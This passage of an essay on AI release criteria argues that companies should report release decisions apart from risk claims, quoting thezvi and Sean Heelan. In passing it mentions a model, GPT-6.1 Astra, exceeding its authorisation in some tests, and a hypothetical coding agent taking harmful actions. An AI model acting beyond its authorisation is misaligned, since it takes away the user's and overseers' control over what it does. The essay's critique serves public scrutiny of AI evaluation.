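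Developers want to keep some discretion over how they apply release criteria. thezvi expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or OpenAI would change the threshold or find another way around it. If a model stayed below the threshold but was obviously risky, he expects them to treat it as having crossed. A sensible person might do the same. But thezvi would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons not to count it.

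The reply is weaker as a defence of how companies describe their release criteria. Surgeons don't publicly describe the criteria for discharging a patient as an extremely high bar for health. When a company's head of safety describes the release decision as a bar for safety and alignment, listeners will naturally think that any system that clears it is safe. Developers can't encourage that interpretation when they announce a product and then fall back on the criteria's more modest purpose when somebody complains.

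Calling something a decision tool also doesn't settle who should bear the harm from a bad decision. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI treats its training as something that must happen, with incidents to be minimised. He thinks the rule should be that OpenAI doesn't interfere with other people's systems, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is OpenAI's problem. A criterion that suits the company's decision may not account for the people with the most reason to object to it.

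### Two sentences instead of one

The simplest way to separate the claims is to give each its own sentence. One reports the release decision, with the criterion, its version and the date. The other describes the risk, including the harms the company considered, the setting, how likely the company thinks those harms are, and how sure it is. "We have approved this model for release" is a better opening than "this model is safe" because approving a model doesn't make it safe.

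Anthropic could have written of its July models: "We measured a 1.97-fold speed-up in our progress, just below our threshold of 2, but the measurement error is large enough that we may have crossed the threshold. Separately, we judge the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be low." OpenAI could have reported the share of tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorisation and, in a separate sentence, that customers would have found it unreliable.

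A company can say that a new model is "no more dangerous than our last model," which people can check. If it calls the two models "similarly safe," it assumes that the last one was safe. A company that has complied with a law can name the law and what it requires.

For the invented coding agent, the company could write: "The agent met our release criterion by completing 30,000 test tasks without a seriously harmful action. This test cannot rule out as many as 1,000 such actions a day in normal use." Both sentences follow from the same test result. The second would hurt sales, so a company may include it only if a regulator or a large customer insists.
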